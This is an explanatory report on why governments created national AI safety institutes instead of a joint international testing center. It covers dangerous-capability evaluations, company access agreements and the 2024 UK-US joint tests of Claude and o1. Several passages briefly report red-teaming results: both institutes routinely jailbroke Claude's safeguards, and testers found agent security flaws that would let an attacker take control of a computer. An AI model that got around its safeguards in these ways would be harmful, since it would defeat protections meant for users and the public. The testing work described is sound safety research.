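# Why governments built national AI safety institutes instead of a joint international testing center

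## What a joint testing center would be, and what was built instead

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models or develops methods for testing them. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), a loose group through which they compare methods. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have each established an institute since.

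Each of these bodies works for a single government, except the EU's AI Office, which serves 27. No group of states has set up a jointly funded testing center with its own staff, computers and access to the models. Testing each model once, together, would seem more efficient. A handful of companies make the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and the harms that worry governments, such as a cyberattack or an engineered disease, cross borders easily.

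### What a government learns from a test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as mounting a serious cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. Testers give the model tasks and score its answers or actions. The British and American institutes ran these evaluations on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded several such tests, the institutes' material included LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Testing by outsiders before a model's release is called pre-deployment testing, and it is valuable because the results can still affect the decision to release.

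Test results are weaker evidence than they sound. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposed treaties and similar arrangements, report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill probably does not pose that particular risk, but one that passes may still be harmless, since answering questions about biology is very different from helping an amateur produce a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that could persuade a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help. Even a low score may not be reassuring, because a change in the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score considerably, and the testers may simply have asked badly. Britain's institute, UK AISI (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, the AI Security Institute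 since), has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They give a government a warning of uncertain reliability and, if done early enough, some time to act on it.

To get even that much, testers need four things. The first is access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a published standard for outside evaluators that sets open-ended querying as the minimum and a view of the model's internal workings as the ideal. For an unreleased model, a government has to get either kind of access from the developer, by persuasion or by law.

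The center would also need enough computing power to repeat tests and follow up on surprising results. It would need experts, who are scarce. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists six outside organisations known to test frontier models for large-scale risks, though it does not claim the list is complete. Finally, the center would need information about what real attackers are trying to do and where they get stuck. Intelligence services hold much of this information and share it with few partners.

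Ten governments that pool their money can buy more computers and hire more people. Access and threat information are different, because whoever controls them has to agree to provide them and may prefer to deal with one government at a time. This difference shaped much of the later history.

### A center and its weaker substitutes

A joint testing center would be a permanent body funded by several states, with its own staff, computing power and access to models. It would share its results with all members. The usual comparison is CERN, the particle physics organisation near Geneva. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes CERN as both an international institution and a laboratory. CERN dates from 1954, and 23 member states fund it. They contribute according to the size of their economies, but each has one vote. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that larger contributors have sometimes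 tried to gain influence in proportion to their payments, mostly without success.

The comparison with CERN fails in one respect, because CERN owns its accelerators and a testing center would own no frontier models. It would depend on companies, or on the governments with power over those companies, for access to the models it was meant to study.

States can cooperate on testing without building a joint center. The least demanding way is to share methods. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written shortly before the Network's first meeting, gives examples that carry little risk, such as how a country set up its institute, which models it thinks need testing, the software that runs the tests, and what counts as an AI incident. Each state still needs its own testers and its own access to models.

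A joint testing exercise goes further, with several institutes testing the same models and comparing their methods. They pool only their experience, and only for a few months. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined the institutes' roles in the three exercises that the Network has published, and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Some of the others supplied tasks, translations or analysis, but there is no public record that they ran a model. These institutes learn something about method, but the exercise leaves them no more able to test the next model.

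Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one state accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. It could save as much money as a center would. In a version announced by Scale AI, a company that partnered with the American institute to develop tests, developers could test a model once and share the results with the institutes' network "if desired", so the developer would decide whether other governments saw them. Mutual recognition also requires results worth accepting, and if UK AISI is right that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, a foreign government would be accepting another institute's judgement as well as its measurements.

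A center differs from all of these because its members would own the testing capacity in common and receive the same findings, including any that one member would have preferred to keep to itself.

### What the proposals would have pooled

Researchers published several designs for international AI bodies between 2023 and 2025, and the designs differed considerably in what the bodies would have pooled.

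*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped write, describes the closest idea to a joint testing center, an "AI Safety Project". The Project would have pooled money, large computing resources, engineers and leading researchers from around the world, and obtained models through agreements with the main developers. Its purpose was research into making AI systems reliable and hard to misuse, including research on evaluation methods. It did not include a service that would check each new model and report to member governments before release.

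Ho and colleagues acknowledged that developers would hesitate to give a center access to their models, because people with access might copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), imitate the model by collecting its outputs, or work out how to rebuild it. They thought splitting up information and limiting forms of access would partly address this, and they observed that work on evaluations can proceed well through the same kind of remote querying that customers use. If remote querying is enough, a center could do useful work without ever holding the weights. But Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues point to research that finds such access insufficient for many rigorous audits. A center would then have to trade off how much it can learn against how many member states a developer would tolerate.

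Of the other three bodies in the same paper, one would have built scientific consensus, another would have spread access to AI, and the third would have set standards and perhaps monitored compliance. Ho and colleagues warned that the third would face a timing problem, because countries take a long time to agree on international rules while the technology changes quickly.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an evaluations consortium whose members would be AI developers and independent testing organisations. Governments would receive its advice but would not be core members. The consortium, not the developer, would assign evaluators to each new frontier model, accredit them for particular risks and possibly fix the price, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient tester. When one evaluator found an unexpected dangerous ability, the others and the developers would hear of it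 quickly, much as security researchers warn each other about newly discovered software flaws. The testing organisations would keep their own staff and independence.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues said it was unclear how the consortium could be funded. They listed developer fees, government subsidies, CERN-style contributions, and a mixture of these, and worried that governments could influence the consortium's decisions by threatening to cut its budget.

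Belfield (2024) would leave testing with the national institutes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he posted online in July 2025, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The agency would grow out of the Network in five steps, from the institutes' first evaluations to trial inspections of data centers. It would pool rules and, eventually, inspection. The institutes might specialise, with one studying the inner workings of models and another concentrating on biological risks, but each would still belong to its own government. Belfield expected this to take years or decades, noting that the IAEA agreed its model inspection agreement thirteen years after its founding.

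Other plans called for joint AI development. The review by Scholefield and colleagues describes several proposals for joint laboratories, under which only those laboratories could develop models above a certain amount of training computation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) urged middle powers (states with real economic or technical weight that do not lead frontier development) to combine their computing power and train competitive models of their own. An article in Tech Policy Press suggested pooling money instead, with frontier companies paying into a common fund for independent assessments.

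All of these came from researchers and commentators, and official plans are harder to find. Ho and colleagues named two government ideas from 2023 that might have led to multilateral safety research, a British taskforce on large AI models and an American proposal for a Multilateral AI Research Institute, and described both as exploratory. The British taskforce became Britain's national institute within months. Belfield mentions a proposal by Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Drawing on the recommendations of a French national commission, she called for a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI and a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The fund had a different purpose from a testing center, and the organization would have written rules for auditors rather than run a laboratory.

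It is unclear whether any government ever presented its partners with a costed plan for a joint testing center, so saying that governments "chose" national institutes may be misleading. Some may have considered a joint center and rejected it. Others may simply have created the body that a minister had the power to create, without anyone proposing a joint center.

### The economic case, and who would refuse it

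A joint center is attractive because it could save its members money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten states each spend 10 million dollars a year on the same tests of the same models, or 100 million in total. One center could run the tests once for 10 million, plus, say, 5 million to coordinate ten governments. If the members split this equally, each would pay 1.5 million and save 8.5 million a year.

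More generally, if *n* states each spend *c* on identical tests and coordination costs *k*, a member saves *c* − (*c* + *k*)/*n*. In the example, the saving drops to 2.5 million dollars with two members. With nine it is still about 8.3 million, so losing any one state hardly changes what the others pay.

The example makes two unrealistic assumptions. The first is that repeated tests are pure waste. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that while the science is this uncertain, diversity and redundancy among evaluators are the best protection against a wrong result. If a state considers half of its own testing a useful independent check on everyone else's, its net gain from joining falls from 8.5 million to 3.5 million. The second assumption is that all ten states could run the tests on their own if they paid for them. Most could not, because no developer has given them early access. A center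 would give these states knowledge they cannot buy, which would matter much more to them than the savings.

By joining, a government with its own access to unreleased models would give up learning things before others do and deciding what to test and whom to tell. If it values that private access and control at more than 8.5 million dollars a year, it stays out. A state with no access has none of this to lose and should be glad to join.

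The project depends far more on one group than on the other. Adan, Guest and Araujo wrote in 2024 that the American and British institutes had the most developed relationships with companies and might be reluctant to duplicate them at the level of the Network. They thought companies probably shared information with those two governments partly because the companies were located there and so were more open to pressure. If Kenya or Canada stayed out of a center, the other members would pay a little more, but without the United States the center might have nothing unreleased to test.

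In theory, the other nine could pay the holdout to join. They would save 76.5 million dollars between them and the holdout would save 8.5 million, so if the nine give up nothing by joining, a deal is possible as long as the holdout values its privileges at less than 85 million. No such deal has happened, which suggests either that the privileges are worth far more than the cost of testing or that governments don't regard an early look at a strategic technology as something to sell. Either way, cost is unlikely to have stopped a joint center.

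### Five explanations and how to test them

Five explanations for the lack of a joint center recur, and more than one can be true. The table lists each one's claim and the kind of evidence that would count for or against it.

| Explanation | Claim | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One ministry can open an institute in months; a treaty body takes years | Institutes were testing models before talks on a joint body could have finished | The rush passes and states still build no center |
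| Secrecy | Tests use classified threat information and expose model details that states will not share | Results pass between old intelligence partners and stop there | States keep testing separate even where nothing is sensitive |
| Company preference | Developers grant access voluntarily and want to pick which governments get it | Access agreements restrict what an institute may pass on | Developers ask for one common tester, or law removes their choice and no center follows |
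| Immature science | Nobody knows which tests work, so a center would have no settled method | Institutes test the same model and reach different results | Methods converge and nothing changes |
| United States policy | Most frontier developers are American, so little can happen without Washington | Cooperation shrinks or changes purpose with a new administration | The gap is older than the policy change, or other states could proceed alone and do not |

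Published predictions differ on what AI companies would want. Belfield expected developers to want harmonisation, because it would spare them from supplying the same information repeatedly in different formats. Adan, Guest and Araujo expected them to keep separate agreements, because a company may want to decide case by case who sees what, and because some members, especially the EU's AI Office, can regulate as well as test. Both could be right, since a company can want a single format and still want to choose who receives the information. If a developer offered early access to a body whose membership it does not control, that would be a sign that it was willing to give up that choice.

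Immature science is the hardest of the five to assess because it can support either side. Uncertain methods make it hard to say what a center would do at first, and they make separate attempts valuable. But Ho and colleagues wanted a pooled laboratory precisely because few experts were available to work on an unsolved problem, and physicists built CERN before they had settled answers. So the state of the science may explain the lack of a body that certifies models much better than it explains the lack of a joint research center.

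The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) cites the American institute as proof that bodies housed in government are politically fragile, since Washington dismantled and repurposed it in less than two years. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The change of government that year may explain why the Network grew no stronger, but the decision to build nationally dates from 2023, under an administration that supported safety testing. That decision has to be explained by American interests that both administrations shared, or by something other than American policy.

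Models already on the market help separate some of these causes. Anyone can query them, so a joint center could test them without a special agreement or access to the weights. Britain and the United States recognized this when they agreed in 2024 to hold at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. If states have not set up a common tester even for released models, then secrecy and the companies' wishes cannot fully explain its absence, and speed, the state of the science or lack of interest must account for more of it.

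## Bletchley Park, 2023: the first two institutes are national

The body that became Britain's AI Safety Institute began as a plan to help the country build and buy AI. On 24 April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce (a foundation model is a large model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that can do many kinds of task). In the press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers based the taskforce on the country's Covid vaccine taskforce. They wanted "sovereign" national capability, wider use of AI across the economy, and pilots in public services within six months. They mentioned safety often, mostly as a condition for public trust, but announced no plan to test private companies' models.

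Over the summer the purpose changed. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, opened London Tech Week on 12 June. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said he wanted Britain to be both the intellectual and the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He promised a global summit on AI safety that year and announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for research. In September the government renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce and told Parliament that the new name reflected its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. Viscount Camrose, a minister, later conceded to a parliamentary committee that the tone of the government's March 2023 AI white paper had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety.

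Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, became the Taskforce's chair in June. In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), he wrote that when he arrived, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Hogarth tracked progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience, and the total reached 50 after 11 weeks and 150 after 18. This measure counts time and not results, but it shows how little expertise the government started with. Hogarth (2023) reported in October that persuading leading researchers to join was the hardest part of the job because the state could not match what companies paid, so he appealed to the Taskforce's mission.

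His advisory board included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, as well as two security officials, the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Outside partners supplied skills the team lacked. One was ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

None of this needed a new law or a foreign partner's consent. The Taskforce was part of an existing department, whose senior civil servant answered for its spending under ordinary Treasury rules, and its director came directly from the prime minister's private office. Ministers were able to change its job from promoting AI to testing it in less than five months. A body with ten member governments would probably have had to renegotiate its mandate first.

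### Two announcements in a week

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at the Royal Society on 26 October, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park. On 1 November Kamala Harris, the American vice president, announced a US institute in a speech at the US embassy in London. In The National's *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, Stickings (2023) described this as an imitation of Britain's move. On 30 October President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department new duties, which the institute was to help carry out. The department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

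The two institutes shared a name but had rather different jobs. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, the American institute would help develop standards for testing models and marking AI-generated content, and would provide environments where researchers could evaluate risks. NIST (2023) described a consortium of outside participants as a core element of the institute. The British institute was a laboratory from the start. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four priorities for early tests: misuse, such as help with cybercrime or weapons; harms to society, such as biased outputs; the strength of a model's safeguards; and the possibility that people might lose control of a system. The institute would not regulate, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for release decisions.

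*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) is the best early comparison of the two institutes. The table combines its figures with those from the British government and the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 26 October 2023 | 1 November 2023 |
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
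| Early money | £100 million at first, then a yearly sum to 2030 | $10 million for 2024–25 |
| Early staff | One AI researcher in June 2023; more than 30 technical researchers about a year later | About a dozen by October 2024 |
| Power to regulate | None | None |

In the founding paper, the British government called its £100 million an initial investment in the Taskforce, though Araujo and colleagues give the figure as "£100 million until 2030", which reads like a total. The government also promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money, but gave no figure for the yearly sum. If later governments kept that promise, the total would exceed £100 million.

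On either reading, Britain spent far more than the United States, though most of the leading companies were American. The US government had power over developers but very few staff, while Britain had more staff but very little power over the companies. That looks like a good reason for the two governments to merge their efforts, at least with each other. They also drew on the same few experts. Christiano, who advised the Taskforce in September 2023, joined the leadership of the American institute the following April.

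Araujo and colleagues found that by October 2024 only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans. Japan, which set up the third institute in February 2024, intended to use other countries' research and had ruled out doing its own.

### What the summit's texts promised

The summit produced separate texts on separate days, with different signatories. On 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories accepted that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that many of the risks are international and best addressed by cooperation.

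The signatories' plans were much more national than their diagnosis. Each country would build its own policies, which might differ with its circumstances and laws, and develop its own public capability. Together they agreed to support a network of scientific research, working through existing forums. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measured and managed dangerous capabilities. The declaration created no testing body and set aside no money for one.

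The next day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU discussed testing in a smaller meeting with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The UK government published the result as a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). The other 18 countries that had agreed the declaration, including China, did not take part.

This statement already contains most of the arrangement that followed. Each government would arrange outside evaluations of the frontier models "developed within their countries", under its own law, and would work with governments of "aligned interests" where appropriate. Read literally, that gives most of the testing to the United States. Eight of the ten companies were American, Google DeepMind was the London-based arm of one of those eight, and only Mistral, in France, had no American parent. Another clause preserved governments' right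 to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory, which left Britain room to test American models too.

Governments also planned to share test results with countries where a model would be deployed, but only where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", which the government holding the results would decide. The other plans were even weaker: common good practice, staff exchanges, joint research, and shared methods leading "in due course" to shared standards. Britain also offered to help other countries develop their own capability to test, which assumed that many countries would do their own testing.

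The companies' promises were less clear. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called their agreement to work together on testing new models before release a landmark, while Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described it as non-binding. The companies acknowledged a responsibility to test their own models and the value of outside evaluation. The statement did not oblige them to hand over a model, wait for results before releasing it, or change anything if a test went badly. Britain's access rested on promises the companies had made in June. Sunak said they had now agreed to deepen those promises, which they later turned into agreements with individual governments.

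Other governments welcomed the British institute in the UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said the US and British institutes would work "in lockstep", and Singapore agreed to build testing tools with Britain. Germany was "interestedly taking notice". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, applauded Britain for creating an institute with its own testing capacity. Smith and other executives were commenting on a national body that already existed, so their praise is weak evidence of how they would have received a joint one. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted the two institutes among the summit's major tangible outcomes.

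### The reasons ministers gave

Most of the reasons ministers gave in 2023 for testing AI inside government would support a joint center equally well. Sunak's favourite was that companies should not mark their own homework, but an international laboratory would solve that problem as thoroughly as a British one. He also argued that a government needs to understand AI before it writes laws about it, and a joint center could provide that understanding just as well.

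In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society, Sunak (2023) made two arguments that do favour a national body. He said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that only nation states had the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe. In the institute's founding paper, his government gave the practical reason that such tests require "very sensitive knowledge". The need for secrecy is a serious objection to a center with 28 members, but a weaker one to a center with two or three, because Britain and the United States already exchange secrets. It does not apply to the institute's work on matters such as bias, where little is secret.

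Sunak also said that Britain was the right place for the first institute because the companies had trusted it, uniquely in the world, with privileged access. How far that trust extended is unclear. When the Taskforce became the institute, the government wrote that it would *seek* the same access for the new body, which suggests that the promise may not have carried over automatically within the same ministry. A company would have had even less reason to think that its promise to Britain covered France or South Korea.

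Both governments were open about wanting influence. Sunak argued that leadership in AI safety would bring jobs and investment to Britain, and his government called the institute a "global hub" based there. According to The Washington Times (2023), Harris declared that the Biden administration would lead in setting international rules for AI. *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (White House, 2023) presented the initiatives as a demonstration of American leadership. Neither government argued in these texts that a joint center would cost it influence, but this is easy to infer, since a prime minister who wants his country to be the home of an institution will not be eager to put it under a board of foreign governments.

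### Speed, and how much it explains

The idea that governments chose national institutes for speed is also partly an inference. Officials talked about pace constantly. Sunak promised Hogarth "authority and agility" in the UK government's announcement of his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, and Hogarth headed a section of his first report "Moving fast matters". But they were comparing that pace with the pace of ordinary government and of the AI companies. In their speeches and reports from that year, officials did not weigh a national institute against a treaty body.

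The case is still strong. At the end of October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) expected a handful of companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024. Anyone hoping to test those models before release had at most eight months to prepare, and the government made being ready in time the British institute's first milestone. The UK AI Safety Institute seems to have met it, reporting in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, less than ten months after ministers announced the £100 million.

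A new treaty organisation would hardly have had time to appoint a director by then. Belfield's nuclear precedent overstates the gap, because letting foreign inspectors into a nuclear plant is a far greater concession than letting foreign researchers query a model. Even so, a joint center negotiated at the usual diplomatic pace would have opened too late to test the models that worried governments in 2023.

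Araujo and colleagues do not address why the institutes emerged, but they add two advantages of the national form. The first institutes gained from being small, expert and free of complicated procedure. Being part of a government probably also helped them obtain models, because a company that refused could expect tougher enforcement later. An international body would have found it hard to stay small, expert and free of such procedure, and would have had the same leverage over companies only if its members let it rely on their laws.

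The need for speed explains well why the first institutes were national. It explains much less well why no joint institution followed, because governments could have pooled resources without a treaty. Britain could have invited partners to contribute money and staff to its institute under a simple exchange of letters and left the formalities for later. The governments at Bletchley could also have commissioned a plan for a joint center, due at the next summit, while the national institutes did the urgent work. Instead, they agreed to a network of institutes at Seoul in 2024.

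China's presence may help explain why the summit was the wrong place to propose a joint testing center. In his closing speech, Sunak defended inviting China by saying that a serious strategy had to engage all the leading AI powers, and he was proud that China had signed the declaration. Yet he described the testing agreement as one among "like-minded governments" and did not explain why the group was narrower. The likely reason is that China, as a full member of a joint center, would learn what American models could do in a cyberattack and where their safeguards failed. But that concern cannot explain why the eleven participants who discussed testing, none of them a rival of the United States, did not set up a joint center among themselves.

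### The review that states did share

The same governments did agree to pool expert assessment of AI research. On 26 October Sunak publicly suggested a global panel of experts, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the world's governments. A week later, on 2 November, Britain announced in its *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) that the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support it. The result is now called the International AI Safety Report.

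Bengio would chair a group of academics who would summarise the best existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI and identify where more research was needed. The group would produce no new material and recommend no policies. A panel that included representatives of the countries at the summit and other partners would advise the group, and the first report was due before the next summit.

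Testing requires access to models, computing power, experts and information about real threats, but a literature review requires only experts. It uses published research, so companies don't have to give access to their models and intelligence services don't have to share files. China could take part without learning anything that wasn't already public. Because the report makes no recommendations, a government can support it without accepting any conclusion about what it should do.

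Disagreement is also much easier to handle in a review. If two studies reach different answers about whether a model helps with biological weapons, the review can describe both. A testing center would have to give its members a more definite answer about a model that a company was about to release, and one member might be that company's home government, with jobs and prestige at stake.

States were therefore willing to cooperate in the autumn of 2023, at least where cooperation required little of them and revealed nothing, which counts against the idea that they had no interest in joint work. The review's success does not show which obstacle stopped them from going further, because the review avoided all three: secrecy, the companies' wishes and the immaturity of the tests.

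Even the shared report was organized by one country. Britain commissioned it, chose a chair who already sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, and supplied a secretariat housed in its own AI Safety Institute.

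## The companies' access agreements with individual governments, 2023 to 2026

When Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, three companies had promised the government early access to their models. Nobody had written down how long before a release the testers would get a model, which version they would get, or what the company would do if they found something dangerous. Over the next two and a half years, governments and developers settled some of these questions in separate agreements, most of them with Britain or the United States.

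### From promises to signed agreements

The Financial Times reported that by February 2024 the companies had pressed the British government to explain which tests the institute was running, how long they would take, and what would happen if it found a risk. In April, Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024), citing people close to the matter, described patchy access. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not let the institute test them first. Anthropic had released its latest models in March without such a test, and its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing a nice idea that was very difficult to implement. Only London-based Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-deployment testing. UK AISI had announced in February that its pre-deployment testing had begun, which is consistent with Politico's account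 if it was mostly testing Google DeepMind's models.

On 1 April 2024 Gina Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum linking the two national institutes. The governments agreed to align their scientific methods, build a common set of tests, explore staff exchanges, and share information about models' capabilities and risks. The memorandum placed no duty on any company. Its first visible use came in June, when Anthropic, a Californian company, released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and announced that UK AISI had tested the model beforehand and shared the results with the American institute, which did not yet have an access agreement of its own.

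According to Zhu's *OpenAI collaborates with US AI Safety Institute for early safety testing*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the American institute early access to the company's next major model. OpenAI had already made a similar deal with Britain, and critics were attacking its safety practices at the time. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It would receive major new models before and after their release, do research with the companies on evaluation, and suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with its British counterpart. OpenAI later described its agreements as voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

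The US agreements continued after the change of administration in 2025, though on new terms. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the existing ones had been renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the existing ones as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which brings the total to five developers. If Politico was right, Google DeepMind had let British testers see its models about two years before it signed with the Americans.

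Britain also signed broad memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. These covered both work with UK AISI and plans to use the companies' products in public services. Google DeepMind signed a research agreement with UK AISI in December 2025. Microsoft announced its British and American agreements together in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Anthropic signed a memorandum on evaluation methods with Japan's institute in October 2025.

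### What an agreement provides

The developers and governments have announced their testing agreements but have not published the full terms, so outsiders have to infer them from the announcements and from accounts of particular tests.

Under the American agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before its public release and continue assessing it afterwards, but NIST announced no minimum period for the work. In 2024 the two institutes noted that they had tested with limited time and resources. By July 2026, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*, the US government was pressing developers to submit models a month before release. A month is probably long enough to run existing tests and repeat any that give surprising results, but it is short for developing a test for an unexpected ability.

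The developer then gives the testers access, often to a version that is never released to the public. NIST reported that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it for help with a pathogen may learn only that it refuses. With the safeguards off, the tester can measure what the model can do, which matters if an attacker finds a way around the refusals. Testers also need the ordinary version to measure how hard it is to get around the refusals.

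According to OpenAI's 2025 post, the company gave UK AISI versions of its models trained to comply with any request, prototypes of its safeguards, and the private reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for misuse. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer during a session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Such testing benefits the developer as much as the government, which helps explain why companies volunteer for it.

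In the United States, CAISI convenes a taskforce called TRAINS, through which evaluators from other agencies may take part in the testing and give feedback. Some of the testing can happen in classified settings. The results go to the American government and to the developer, which decides whether to make improvements. NIST says one purpose of the agreements is to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". A government that uses test results to judge how far ahead its own companies are has a reason not to share them with ten other governments.

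No government has announced an agreement that lets it stop a release, and developers disagree about whether an agreement should allow this. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of OpenAI's June 2026 policy framework, notes that the evaluator in that framework could not block deployment, whereas Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse it.

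The terms on publishing results are the hardest to establish, but practice suggests that developers have considerable influence over what is published. When UK AISI published results on five models in May 2024, it replaced their names with colours, even though the models were already on the market. In September 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation that named models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anyone could download those models, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them and owed no company confidentiality.

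By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The figure is difficult to interpret because NIST included assessments made after release, did not name the models, and did not report how often a test led a company to change something. UK AISI counts models rather than evaluations, and reported in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 in two years.

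### Two governments test the same model

Governments came closest to pooling their testing of unreleased models in late 2024, when the British and American institutes both tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October and OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December. The institutes published a joint report on each model.

The two institutes tested the new Claude in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. They tested o1 in the same areas except safeguards. Each institute ran its own tasks. Both compared the new model with older ones, and for Claude these were its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The hacking results are the most instructive because both institutes measured much the same skill with different tasks.

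| Model tested | American test: 40 public hacking exercises | British test: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% solved (best older model: 35%) | 36% solved (best older model: 29%) |
| o1 | 45% solved (best comparison model: 35%) | 36% solved (best comparison model: 46%) |

The new Claude scored slightly below the best older model on the American tasks and above it on the British ones. o1 did the reverse, leading on the American tasks and trailing by ten points on the British ones. Some of this is noise. With 40 tasks, each is worth 2.5 points, so the scores of 32.5% and 35% mean 13 solved tasks against 14. The American result for o1 is firmer, since o1 solved every task that any comparison model had solved and three cryptography tasks that none of them had.

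A joint center that ran only one of these sets of tasks would have given its members a single, clear and possibly misleading ranking. A center could run both sets, but someone first has to write the second one, and in 2024 a second government did so because it had its own institute. Both institutes could routinely get around the version of Claude's safeguards that they tested by using jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its rules). The new Claude did modestly better than the older models on both institutes' software development tasks. Neither report included a verdict on whether the model was safe to release.

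The tests were joint in a limited sense. In June 2024 only Britain had tested Claude, and it shared its findings with the American institute. By October that institute had its own agreement with Anthropic. Each government then tested under its own agreement with the developer, and the memorandum between the governments let them compare results. The companies had to consent to each government separately.

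Negotiating access government by government becomes unwieldy as more states join. If *g* governments each want access to the models of *d* developers, they need *g* × *d* agreements with companies, plus up to *g*(*g* − 1)/2 agreements among themselves. Two governments and two developers need four agreements with companies and up to one between governments. Ten governments and five developers would need 50 and up to 45, while a joint center would need five agreements with developers and one founding agreement. In May 2026, the British and Australian institutes agreed to share information on frontier capabilities and their research findings, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Each developer still has to grant access to its unreleased models.

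### Do developers prefer one government at a time?

Nearly every access agreement so far is between one company and one government. No group of states has offered companies a joint center to sign with, and the EU's AI Office relies on legal powers to demand access instead. The agreements are therefore weak evidence that companies prefer to deal with one government at a time. A company that signed with Britain in 2024 might also have accepted a joint request from ten governments.

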